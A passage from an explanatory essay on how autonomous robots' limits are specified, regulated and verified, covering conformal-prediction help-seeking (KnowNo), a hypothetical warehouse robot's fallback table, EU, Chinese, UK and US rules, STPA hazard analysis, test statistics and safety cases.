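Cruise's car moved without asking for help, and Waymo's cars asked for help more often than the available staff could handle. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to set the threshold for asking from data, for robots that plan with a language model. The method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's confidence scores into a set of plausible answers. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose.

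Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot to bring the blue bin. The planner lists four possible actions and gives each a confidence score. The scores in this example are invented.

| Option | Two blue bins in view | One blue bin in view |
|---|---|---|
| A. Take the left bin | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| B. Take the right bin | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| C. Take the bin below | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| D. Take the bin at the packing station | 0.04 | 0.02 |

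The threshold comes from calibration. The integrator collects, say, 400 earlier requests for which the right action is known, and calculates for each

$$\kappa = 1 - \text{confidence in the right action}$$

To allow an error rate $\epsilon$ of 15%, the integrator sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, since $\lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341$. If that value is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$. When two blue bins are in view, it keeps A and B and therefore asks, but when there is only one, it keeps only A and goes ahead.

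The method works because the right action scored at least 0.20 in 341 or more of the 400 calibration cases, and a new request of the same kind will probably follow the same pattern. Formally, if $C(x)$ is the set for situation $x$ and $y$ is the right action,

$$\Pr\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

If the integrator allows an error rate of only 5%, the threshold might fall to 0.06. The robot would then keep both A and B even with one blue bin in view, and would ask in that case too.

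The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, where E was "an option not listed here". It still met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model. For jobs with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest confidence in the sequence. In a test with a real arm that sorted toy food, they set a target of 75% and the robot completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, though each trial involved sorting only three items.

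The main assumption is that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the warehouse starts using transparent bins, the 85% no longer applies until the integrator recalibrates. Success also requires the planner to receive a correct description of the scene, the arm to be able to carry out the chosen action, and people to answer correctly, which approval fatigue makes less likely. The guarantee covers the average over all requests, so the remaining 15% could include every request that involves a ladder. An integrator should therefore calibrate dangerous types of job separately or make the robot ask about them every time.

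Later research has tried to extend this to machines that choose movements many times in a row. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty of each token a VLA outputs to predict when the VLA needs help. It treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline for diagnosis but concludes that long sequences of movement need methods designed for them. *ENCP* (2026) found the same weakness in robots that follow directions through buildings. The standard method's set of possible actions included the right one in only 85% of steps when the target was 90%, and in 61% when the target was 70%. The new method exceeded both targets, but its sets were much larger, averaging 6.7 actions instead of 2.6 at the 90% target.

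*ENCP* also measured what asking achieves in simulation:

| Share of steps in which the robot asks | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71.2% |
| 6.4% | 76.9% |
| 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 68.7% | 98.8% |

The helper in this test was the simulator, which had the whole map and never made a mistake, so human helpers would achieve less.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on completed tasks instead of single steps. They train a small model to estimate how far the VLA's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run whole tasks with each candidate and count the failures. A candidate passes only if a robot that fails as often as the limit allows would be unlikely to have so few failures. For example, with ten candidates,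 a limit of 10% failures and 95% overall confidence, a candidate may fail at most 2 of 100 test runs. In simulation, the method raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points over the same kind of model without help, and it met the chosen target in most but not all settings.

In Liu and colleagues' system, the expert supplies the movement, which is much harder than choosing between two bins. A warehouse would need somebody with remote controls, and the robot would have to hold still until that person was ready. KnowNo suits the example robot better because its planner can ask a worker one short question before the robot moves.

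### The example robot's fallback table

The robot's minimal risk condition is to stand still with its brakes on and its arm lowered, in a parking bay outside the exit routes. Its gripper has to stay closed without power so that it doesn't drop the bin. There is a bay at each end of every aisle. In a 30-metre aisle, the nearest bay is at most 15 metres away, so the robot can reach it within 50 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. The numbers are hypothetical, as before.

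| Trigger | Response | Time allowed | Default | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a person, or any unexplained bump | Stop where it is, sound an alarm, call the supervisor | None | Stay still | Someone on the spot who has looked under and around the robot |
| Safety scanner fails | Stop where it is | None | Stay still | Technician |
| Fire alarm | Drive to a bay at 0.3 m/s | 60 s | Stop beside the racking | Supervisor, after the all-clear |
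| Light below 120 lux | Lower the arm and drive to a bay at 0.3 m/s, using the scanner | 60 s | Stop beside the racking | The robot, above 140 lux |
| No reply from the stock system for 1 s | Stop and wait 30 s, then drive to a bay in the same aisle | 90 s in total | Stop beside the racking | The robot, once it has a new list of closed aisles |
| More than one plausible bin | Stand still and ask the worker who gave the job | 60 s | Skip the job and report it | The worker, by answering |
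| More than five questions waiting for the supervisor | All robots stop taking jobs and drive to bays | 60 s | Stop beside the racking | Supervisor, a few robots at a time |

The rows are in order of priority. If the fire alarm sounds after the robot has touched somebody, the robot stays still, even in an exit route, because the person may be underneath it. The site therefore needs a brake release that lets workers push the robot away by hand. They could also use it to free anyone the robot has pinned against a rack.

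If the robot treats every unexplained bump as a collision with a person, it will stop needlessly when it clips a pallet. The integrator can reduce these stops by improving the bumper sensors, but should not let the planner classify a bump as harmless. If the robot hits the only worker in the building during a night shift, it will stop correctly but call a supervisor who isn't there, so the alarm has to reach someone who is on call and close enough to help.

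## Who must write the limits down?

The warehouse robot's fallback table relies on a person on call at night, whom only the warehouse operator can name. The table also relies on braking distances, which the firm that built the chassis is best placed to measure. A specification therefore has several authors. Laws and standards assign each of them part of the writing but leave gaps, and some of the most specific official advice is voluntary.

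### What each party has to state

As a working rule, each party should write down what it knows better than the others. For the example robot, the division could look like this:

| Party | What it has to state |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Tasks and robot bodies it has tested, known failures, excluded uses |
| Chassis developer | Payload, braking distance with and without a load, reliability rating of each safety function |
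| Integrator | Permitted conditions, speed and distance limits, the widest authority table it has tested, fallbacks, foreseeable misuse |
| Deployer | Which aisles are closed and when, who may approve a request, who is on call, how workers learn the rules |

The integrator has the most to write because it is the first to see the complete machine. The deployer may tighten the limits it receives but should not loosen them. If $D_I(s)$ is the decision authority that the integrator has tested in situation $s$, and $D_S(s)$ is what the deployer grants on site, then

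$$D_S(s) \subseteq D_I(s)$$

Suppose the integrator tested two retries per grasp. The warehouse can reduce the limit to one. If it wants five, it has to go back to the integrator, because nobody has checked what five retries do to a leaning stack of bins.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has a similar division. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, who build them into an application. Since the 2025 edition treats collaboration as a property of the application, the maker of an arm can state how hard the arm pushes but can't promise that people can safely work beside it. The integrator has to make that promise, because it knows what the gripper holds and where people stand. The wheeled base has its own standard, ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. The integrator therefore also has to deal with hazards that arise only when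 the arm and base are combined, such as the arm reaching sideways while the base is moving.

A company can also take on a manufacturer's duties without noticing. Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, this happens to anyone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan and so creates a hazard that needs new protective equipment. If the warehouse fitted a box cutter to the arm so that the robot could open cartons, for example, the warehouse would have to do the risk assessment for the modified robot.

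### Duties that fall between the parties

In 2018, robots from different manufacturers brought each other to a standstill in the corridors of Changi General Hospital in Singapore because they had no common way to communicate, according to a June 2026 white paper on embodied AI from Enterprise Singapore and ASTM International. Each robot may well have behaved as its maker intended, but they lacked a rule for what to do when they met, and no maker could have written one alone. The hospital's problem led to Open-RMF, free software that coordinates robots from different manufacturers. A warehouse that adds cleaning robots to its bin carriers also needs a right-of-way rule. The deployer has to write it or pay somebody to, since only the deployer knows about both fleets.

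The white paper draws on a July 2025 workshop where more than 140 industry representatives identified five areas in which standards fall short: data governance, the safety and reliability of AI, workplace safety, interoperability, and certification. ASTM and the Singapore Standards Council develop standards, so they have an interest in finding a need for more of them. But several of the gaps are specific enough for a buyer to check against its own contracts.

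If a robot knocks somebody over, the model developer needs the camera footage to find out why, but the deployer holds the footage and the injured worker appears in it. Enterprise Singapore reports that the industry has no shared procedure for using accident data, and that unclear rights already delay the sharing of data for safety work. The parties should agree before the robot's first shift who keeps the footage, for how long, and who may see it.

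An emergency stop button may stop one robot, one zone or the whole fleet. Singapore's Workplace Safety and Health Council, whose advice the white paper reproduces, recommends telling workers what each button stops and displaying this at the button. The integrator knows what each button is wired to, but the deployer briefs the workers and puts up the signs. If the information doesn't reach the workers, they may stop the wrong machine.

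The white paper also finds it unclear whether a certificate relieves the seller of responsibility when a certified machine hurts someone. It calls for standards that separate manufacturers' responsibilities from operators'. It also claims that product liability breaks down when a robot changes its own parameters after sale. That claim is too strong for the EU, whose revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. Countries have not agreed on a common rule.

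Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Gomos (2026), in *The AI-Driven Evolution Of Robotics*, advises companies that buy robots to define the machine's decision-making autonomy in the contract, because ambiguity can lead to disputes over performance and liability. She also recommends that the contract allocate liability for autonomous decisions, require human control and fail-safe mechanisms, and give the buyer a right to audit the vendor. An authority table would make a good annex to such a contract. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it can determine which of them pays for an injury but cannot bind an injured visitor.

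### Which documents are binding?

Everyone covered by a law must follow it. Standards are voluntary, though a law, a customer or an insurer can make one compulsory in practice. In the EU, a machine built to a standard that the European Commission has formally listed is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Companies don't have to follow official guidelines.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Mainly addressed to |
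|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with most duties for high-risk systems postponed | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from January 20, 2027 | Manufacturers, including many integrators |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024, with its authorisation scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Companies behind self-driving cars, operators |
| Chinese ethics guidelines on robots (2026) and automated driving (2025) | Guidance | Research and development organisations |
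| ISO 10218 | Voluntary standard | Robot makers and integrators |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Organisations that deploy AI agents |

People easily confuse the categories. The white paper, for example, describes Singapore's framework as "mandating" limits on risk, although following it is voluntary.

### Documents for the European Union

The AI Act divides duties between a provider, who puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it professionally. For a high-risk system, the provider must keep technical documentation (Article 11) and supply instructions (Article 13). The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight.

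Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The provider either builds in the necessary measures or tells the deployer which ones to take. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An employer must also inform affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

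These articles require a provider to describe how people can intervene, but not to list the decisions that the machine makes alone. A provider could document the stop button well without telling the buyer how many times the robot retries a failed grasp.

The EU has also postponed most of this. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The white paper still gives August 2026 as the date the Act applies in full.

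The Omnibus treats machinery differently from other products. Under the compromise that the EU's governments and Parliament reached in May 2026, the AI Act no longer applies to machinery directly. Instead, the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. A robot sold as a medical device would still come under the AI Act. The warehouse robot could too, if the company used the robot's cameras to evaluate how fast individual workers pack, because monitoring workers' performance is one of the listed high-risk uses.

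For most warehouse robots, then, the relevant law is the Machinery Regulation. It has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. To meet the first requirement, a manufacturer has to define the task and the space, which the whitelist of jobs and aisles would do for the example robot.

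The phrase "self-evolving" clearly covers a VLA that keeps learning while in use. One with frozen parameters is harder to classify, because training produced its behaviour but that behaviour no longer changes. A careful integrator would define the task and movement space in either case, since a tester needs them.

The regulation also sets requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that gives a person information remotely, including alerts about dangerous situations. That person may stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position, but only while they can see the area directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

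On the example robot's night shift, changing every "asks first" entry to "never acts" would therefore not be enough if the supervisory function switched off when the supervisor went home. The warehouse would have to keep it active, perhaps with alerts going to a supervisor at another site. Nobody would have to watch the screen continuously, since the regulation defines this kind of supervision as non-permanent. The regulation also allows the remote supervisor only a few commands, so steering the robot around a ladder from a desk would probably need a different legal basis.

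An independent body must assess a learned component that performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot stops. A VLA that only picks up bins does not need this assessment, so the regulation gives integrators a commercial reason to keep the safety envelope separate from the learned model.

The EU's Machinery Regulation also applies to imported machines, so a Chinese maker that sells in Europe has to meet it, whatever its own government recommends. Chinese robot exports rose by 52% in 2025 to $1.74 billion, according to *出口商品技术指南* (2026), a guide from China's Ministry of Commerce for companies that sell robots abroad.

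### China's guidelines for robots

The official text closest to an authority table comes from China. On November 30, 2026, the Ministry of Science and Technology released ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, prepared by a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee. Under the guidelines, developers of highly autonomous robots, such as those that learn continuously and adapt their behaviour, should set up a dedicated mechanism for human oversight. Wen (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, that these developers should define the boundary between the machine's own decisions and human supervision, and the points where a person has to confirm.

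The guidelines are advisory. Gu (2026), in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力*, reports that they are a reference for research institutions and researchers. English accounts can make them sound mandatory. Global Times, for instance, writes that developers "must" establish the boundaries and confirmation points.

Some of the general recommendations apply to every intelligent robot, which the guidelines define as one that perceives, decides and acts by itself in unstructured or changing surroundings. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that a robot's degree of autonomy should be an important factor in how closely people supervise it. When organisations develop a robot jointly, outsource work or have a third party integrate it, they should specify who is responsible for what. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) adds that developers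 should provide a way to transfer control to a person, who can then suspend, adjust or end the robot's operation.

One recommendation is that developers should not optimise companion robots for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. This is an operating principle in the strict sense, and it applies during training, which a stop button cannot affect.

The clause on boundaries and confirmation points has three weaknesses. It depends on continuous learning and adaptive behaviour, so a developer could argue that a frozen VLA falls outside it, much as under the EU's "self-evolving". It also covers research and development, which leaves out the deployer, the only party that knows whether a supervisor is on shift to confirm anything. Finally, the published accounts do not indicate how many confirmation points are enough or where they belong, so a developer that asks for confirmation before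 every movement and one that asks only before switching the robot on could both claim to have followed the clause.

Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, offers a better criterion in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (Liu, 2026). He argues that supervision means actually being able to understand, judge and intervene. A supervisor who approves 120 requests an hour cannot do this, even if every request passes through a confirmation point.

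China has compulsory rules on ethics review, but they concern the procedure more than the content. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* in 2023 with an instruction to comply. It makes universities, institutes and companies responsible for reviewing their own projects, and it requires an organisation to set up an ethics committee if its AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and nine other departments followed in April 2026 with a pilot guideline on ethics review for AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, projects with highly automated decision-making must also pass a government-led expert review.

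This combination may make the voluntary guidelines more influential than they look. A committee reviewing a robot project needs criteria, and the guidelines are an obvious source. If reviewers start asking for the boundary and the confirmation points, developers will have to write them down to get approval. It is too early to know whether reviewers will do that.

China is also developing product standards. Digital Watch's *Safety and ethics standards for robotics established in China* describes a national standards system for humanoid robots that more than 120 institutions and companies helped write. Its part on safety and ethics covers the whole life of the machine, so it could eventually apply to the deployers that the ethics guidelines omit. World Internet Conference (2026) describes another reference document, from May, that covers the use of AI as well as its development.

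### Who answers for a self-driving car?

Road rules have gone further in assigning responsibility for each decision. China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethics guidelines for driving automation on July 23, 2025, with requirements that vary by level of automation (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*). *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025) describes who is responsible at each level. With driver assistance, the driver remains responsible and must be able to take back control immediately. When a car drives itself but can ask for help, responsibility may fall on the developer, manufacturer or driver, depending on the circumstances. In a fully automated car, the system is expected to take full responsibility for safe driving unless the driver intervenes.

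The middle category is the least satisfactory because it leaves the answer open in the cars where control passes back and forth. Under the last category, somebody still has to name the company behind the driving system, because the system itself cannot pay damages or lose a licence. The 2026 guidelines for robots are clearer because, according to ITHome, they make humans ultimately responsible for a robot's design, development and deployment.

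Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car will need an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, though they still have duties such as insuring it. This protection ends if the car requests a takeover and they fail to respond in the allotted time. Cars with nobody in charge on board will also need a licensed operator. The government authorises each car for particular locations and circumstances, so the ODD becomes part of a legal decision, unlike Tesla's highway limit for Autosteer.

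A planned UN regulation would cover automated driving in general, whereas Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping. It would require manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a safety case, and authorities to check both. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations take effect about six months after the UN formally notifies governments of them, and only in countries that apply them, so the text could not bind any carmaker in 2026.

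### Sector rules in the United States

The United States has no single law on AI in machines, so the rules depend on what the machine does. A carmaker certifies for itself that its cars meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls. States decide whether cars may drive without a person. California, for example, requires a company applying to deploy driverless cars to disclose the ODD and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical robots for the medical uses their makers state. The Federal Aviation Administration puts a certified remote pilot in charge of a small drone, and the pilot normally has to keep it in sight.

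The warehouse robot comes under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which has general rules on guarding machines but has long had no standard specifically for robots. The agency relies partly on the general duty clause of the 1970 act that created it. The clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Published standards such as ISO 10218, which US industry has adopted in its own version, are voluntary, but an inspector can use one against a company that ignored it, as evidence that a hazard was recognised.

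This arrangement puts medical robots under regulators who understand medicine, but it leaves the US without a general rule on which decisions a machine may make alone. A hospital that uses the same wheeled robot to carry linen and to hand instruments to a surgeon could face two sets of regulators, while a warehouse might have no regulator that asks for its robot's authority table.

### Detailed rules or goals?

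Legislators can prescribe what a machine has to do, or they can set a goal and make the manufacturer show that the machine meets it. UN Regulation No. 157 takes the first approach, requiring the car to give the driver ten seconds before it starts a routine stop. The UK act takes the second, with the goal that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Prescription is easier to check. An inspector with a stopwatch can test the ten seconds in an afternoon, and a small company knows what to build without hiring a team of specialists. But a prescriptive rule fits only the kind of machine it was written for. Regulation No. 157 originally capped the speed at 60 km/h, and manufacturers had to wait for an amendment to exceed that. A rule about taking the wheel is no use for a robot without one. A company can also satisfy every number and still sell a machine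 that is dangerous in a way the rules do not cover.

When the law sets a goal, the manufacturer has to deal with hazards that no legislator anticipated, and the manufacturer, which knows the design, has to prove that it has met the goal. Britain moved its offshore oil industry towards this approach after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. The public inquiry recommended that each operator submit a safety case instead of mainly following detailed rules.

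This approach can also fail. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Regulating by goals depends on how well someone checks the argument that a goal has been met, and few labour inspectors are in a position to challenge a robotics company's account of its VLA.

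Some goals are also too vague to check. Li reports that the Chinese driving guidelines expect fully automated cars to at least match humans in driving skills and ethical standards. A tester can compare crash rates, but it is hard to see how they could compare ethical standards.

Companies tend to prefer fewer detailed rules, but Enterprise Singapore reports in its white paper that stakeholders also want clarity and common expectations on data governance, without rigid rules. For interoperability, they want clear interfaces without a standard that dictates how to build the system. For safety limits, however, the paper recommends fixed safeguards that override the AI at critical moments, independent monitors outside the neural network, and certification for a specific setting, such as a hospital ward, instead of general claims.

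It also criticises the present standards as too narrow, arguing that ISO 10218:2025 still deals mainly with static, pre-programmed robots and does not account for VLAs that keep learning after deployment. The criticism is fair when applied to the model, since no formula for separation distance can predict what a VLA will decide. It matters less for the safety envelope, because the required distance to a worker is the same whether a hand-written program or a neural network controls the robot.

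The law should probably prescribe what a company has to write down and leave most of the entries to the company. It could require every machine that chooses its own actions to come with an authority table, a list of permitted conditions, and a fallback with a time limit and a default. Legislators would not have to decide whether a warehouse robot may retry a grasp twice. An inspector could check within an hour that the documents exist and have no blank lines, and after an accident a court could compare them with what the machine did. Numerical limits in the law make sense where the harm is physical and the evidence is good, as with limits on force against the human body. China's clause on boundaries and confirmation points comes close to prescribing an authority table, and it would be stronger if it were binding and also covered deployers.

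Such a law would create paperwork, and as with the Nimrod, companies could fill in the tables without thinking. To make that harder, the law could require a named person at each company to sign the lines the company wrote. For the example robot, the integrator's engineer would sign the line on the 1.7-metre separation distance, and the warehouse manager would sign the line on who is on call at night.

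## How is a specification checked before use?

Before the integrator's engineer approves the 1.7-metre separation distance, somebody has to check whether the robot keeps that distance (verification) and whether it is the right distance (validation). A machine can pass verification and still hurt someone, as when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian while doing what its designers had specified for a side collision.

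NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to switch off its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected the ground. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost. Testing the software against its requirements could not have revealed the problem, because the requirements were incomplete.

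### Finding a missing rule

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps early, ideally before anyone has built the machine. With most older methods, analysts look for parts that might fail. With STPA, they also look for commands that could be dangerous when every part works. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard for the warehouse robot is that the robot or its load comes too close to a person.
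2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The supervisor approves trips, the planner commands the wheels and the arm, and the sensors report to the planner.
3. Go through each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why the controller might give the command in that situation.

The third step uses four categories. Here they are for the command to drive:

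| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The robot stays in an exit route when the fire alarm sounds |
| The controller gives it | The robot drives on through a closed aisle after an interruption, although somebody has come in since the supervisor approved the trip |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The robot sets off before it has lowered its arm |
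| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The robot keeps driving after its load has caught on a rack |

The second row reveals a gap in the example robot's own specification. Suppose the supervisor approves a trip into aisle 12, and a lamp fails while the robot is inside. The robot follows its fallback table and drives to the bay at the end of the aisle. An electrician arrives, climbs a ladder and replaces the lamp. The light rises above 140 lux, which allows the robot to restart by itself. Its approval covers one trip, which isn't over, so the robot sets off towards the electrician, whom the supervisor didn't know about.

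The light meter is accurate, the approval is genuine and the robot has followed every line of its specification, but the specification lacks a rule that approvals expire when a fallback interrupts a trip. Such a rule would make the robot request approval again before it moves. The scanner might still stop the robot, but it could miss someone leaning out from a ladder. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work in the worst case.

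Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, found the same gap in a medical robot. MammoBot is a prototype whose two arms hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, because radiation prevents staff from doing so. The team combined STPA with SHARD, a method in which analysts ask what would happen if a step were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They began with 19 requirements, tightened all of them and added eight. One new requirement is that the robot recheck the patient's posture, its planned movement and the patient's readiness after any interruption.

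The first requirement for the robotic X-ray system was that it respond to the radiographer's commands in less than a second. This requirement is exact and easy to test, but a robot could pass the test by moving its arms before the patient was ready. In the revised version, the system carries out a command only after the safety checks, and the one-second limit starts when those checks are complete.

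Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as provably complete. They also report that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every one of many comparisons. Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Even with complete categories, the list of situations can be incomplete, because somebody still has to think of cases like the electrician. For this reason, Stefanakos and colleagues involved radiographers and a charity for people with spinal injuries. They derived their refined requirements from a model of the procedure, not from use with patients, and describe them as inputs to later testing rather than guarantees of safety.

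### Scenarios and edges

Once the specification is corrected, testers can check whether the robot follows it. They can test some parts completely. The output of the small program that blocks routes through closed aisles depends only on which of 20 aisles is involved, whether it is closed and whether the supervisor has approved the trip. That makes 80 cases, which a computer can run in under a second. Testers can't list every case for the planner, because workers can ask for the same bin in countless ways, so they have to sample its behaviour.

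Testers usually organise the sample by scenario. A scenario describes how a situation develops, such as a worker stepping out from behind a rack, and leaves some values open, such as the worker's speed and distance. If testers choose three values for each of the nine conditions in the robot's ODD, they get $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations. Fifteen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values at least once, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as dim light, a full load and a nearby forklift. A program can also search for failures by varying the values to lower the robot's robustness score, which measures how close it came to breaking a rule.

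Testers often report coverage as a percentage, which means little without the list of scenarios it is based on. A robot that has passed 100% of the listed scenarios may never have been tested with plastic sheeting hanging across an aisle.

The edges of the ODD need more tests than the middle because the robot has the least margin there. For the light limit, testers could start at 121 lux, with a full load and three people nearby, and check that the robot still works properly. They could then dim the lamps to 119 lux and see whether it leaves. Finally, they could switch the lights off, because the robot still has to reach its bay during a power cut. For conditions that the robot cannot sense, they can break the site's rule on purpose, for example by wetting the floor of an open aisle, with a dummy in place of a worker.

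### Simulation

In a simulator, testers can stage thousands of collisions overnight without hurting anyone. The results depend on how closely the simulator imitates friction, sensor noise and the way people move. The simulator also contains only the hazards that somebody has programmed.

The integrator can measure the simulator's error by repeating a random selection of the simulated tests on the real robot. Suppose the simulated robot always stops in 0.375 metres, but the real one takes up to 0.43 metres. Any simulated near miss of less than about 6 centimetres could then be a collision in the warehouse. The integrator has to correct the simulator or add the difference to the safety margin.

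With Agarwal's safety filter, a simulated arm touched the obstacle in 13.2% of attempts and a physical arm in 3 of 16, or 19%. With only 16 attempts, the physical arm's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 46%. That range is too wide to tell whether the simulation underestimated the rate of contact, even if the two set-ups had been identical.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every case at once, including those no tester would think of. But it always has the form

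$$A_1 \ \text{and} \ A_2 \ \text{and} \ \dots \ \text{and} \ A_k \ \Rightarrow \ \text{the robot obeys the rule}$$

where $A_1$ to $A_k$ are assumptions. An engineer can prove that the safety envelope always stops the example robot before it reaches a rack, assuming that the brakes deliver 3 m/s², the scanner measures distance to within a known error and the monitor runs 50 times a second. On a damp floor, the brakes might deliver only half of that, and the robot would need twice the distance to stop. The proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to that robot.

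Collisions occurred with Hu and colleagues' filter despite their proof, so each assumption needs its own evidence. Tests can establish the braking rate on a dry floor, and the robot's wheel-slip check can detect when the floor is no longer dry.

Proving that a machine follows a rule also doesn't correct mistakes in the rule. Before the analysis of aisle 12, an engineer could have proved that the robot always follows its fallback table, including the line that restarts it while the electrician is on the ladder.

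### How many clean trials?

When testers can only sample, they need to know how much a run without failures is worth. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot fails in one trial. The chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

for small $p$ gives an upper bound of

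$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the robot drops a bin in fewer than 1 in 10,000 lifts, testers need about 30,000 lifts without a drop. Each drop increases the number of lifts they need.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

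At 60 lifts an hour, 30,000 lifts take 500 hours, which is feasible. A staged test in which a dummy moves out from behind a rack might take five minutes to set up and run. Thirty thousand of those would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of eight-hour working days.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent of one another. If the robot lifts the same bin 30,000 times in one aisle, testers learn little about the other 18 permitted aisles. If the developer changes the software after a failure, testers can't simply add new trials to the earlier count, because the earlier trials were run on the old software.

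Testing alone is impractical for very rare failures. A protective stop at performance level d is limited to one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing by testing that it meets this limit would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years with one robot. Safety engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known reliability of the parts and from design features such as duplicate circuits that check each other.

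Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about twelve and a half years. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

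Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries. Large fleets can accumulate the miles after release, but then the public is taking part in the test. Their report suggested developing other kinds of evidence, including simulators, scenario tests, mathematical models and pilot studies. None of these is enough alone, so a company needs a way to combine them.

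### The safety case

A safety case is a way to check a specification using claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person walking towards it". Evidence is a test result, calculation or record. The argument is the reason the evidence is enough to support the claim.

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for safety cases for autonomous machines. The US standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard lists the subjects a safety case must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it does not set an acceptable crash rate or prescribe particular tests. The warehouse robot's integrator could use the same approach.

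The following fragment, which uses hypothetical tests, covers the claim about a person who walks towards the robot. The argument is that if all four supporting claims hold, the separation formula guarantees that the robot will stop before contact.

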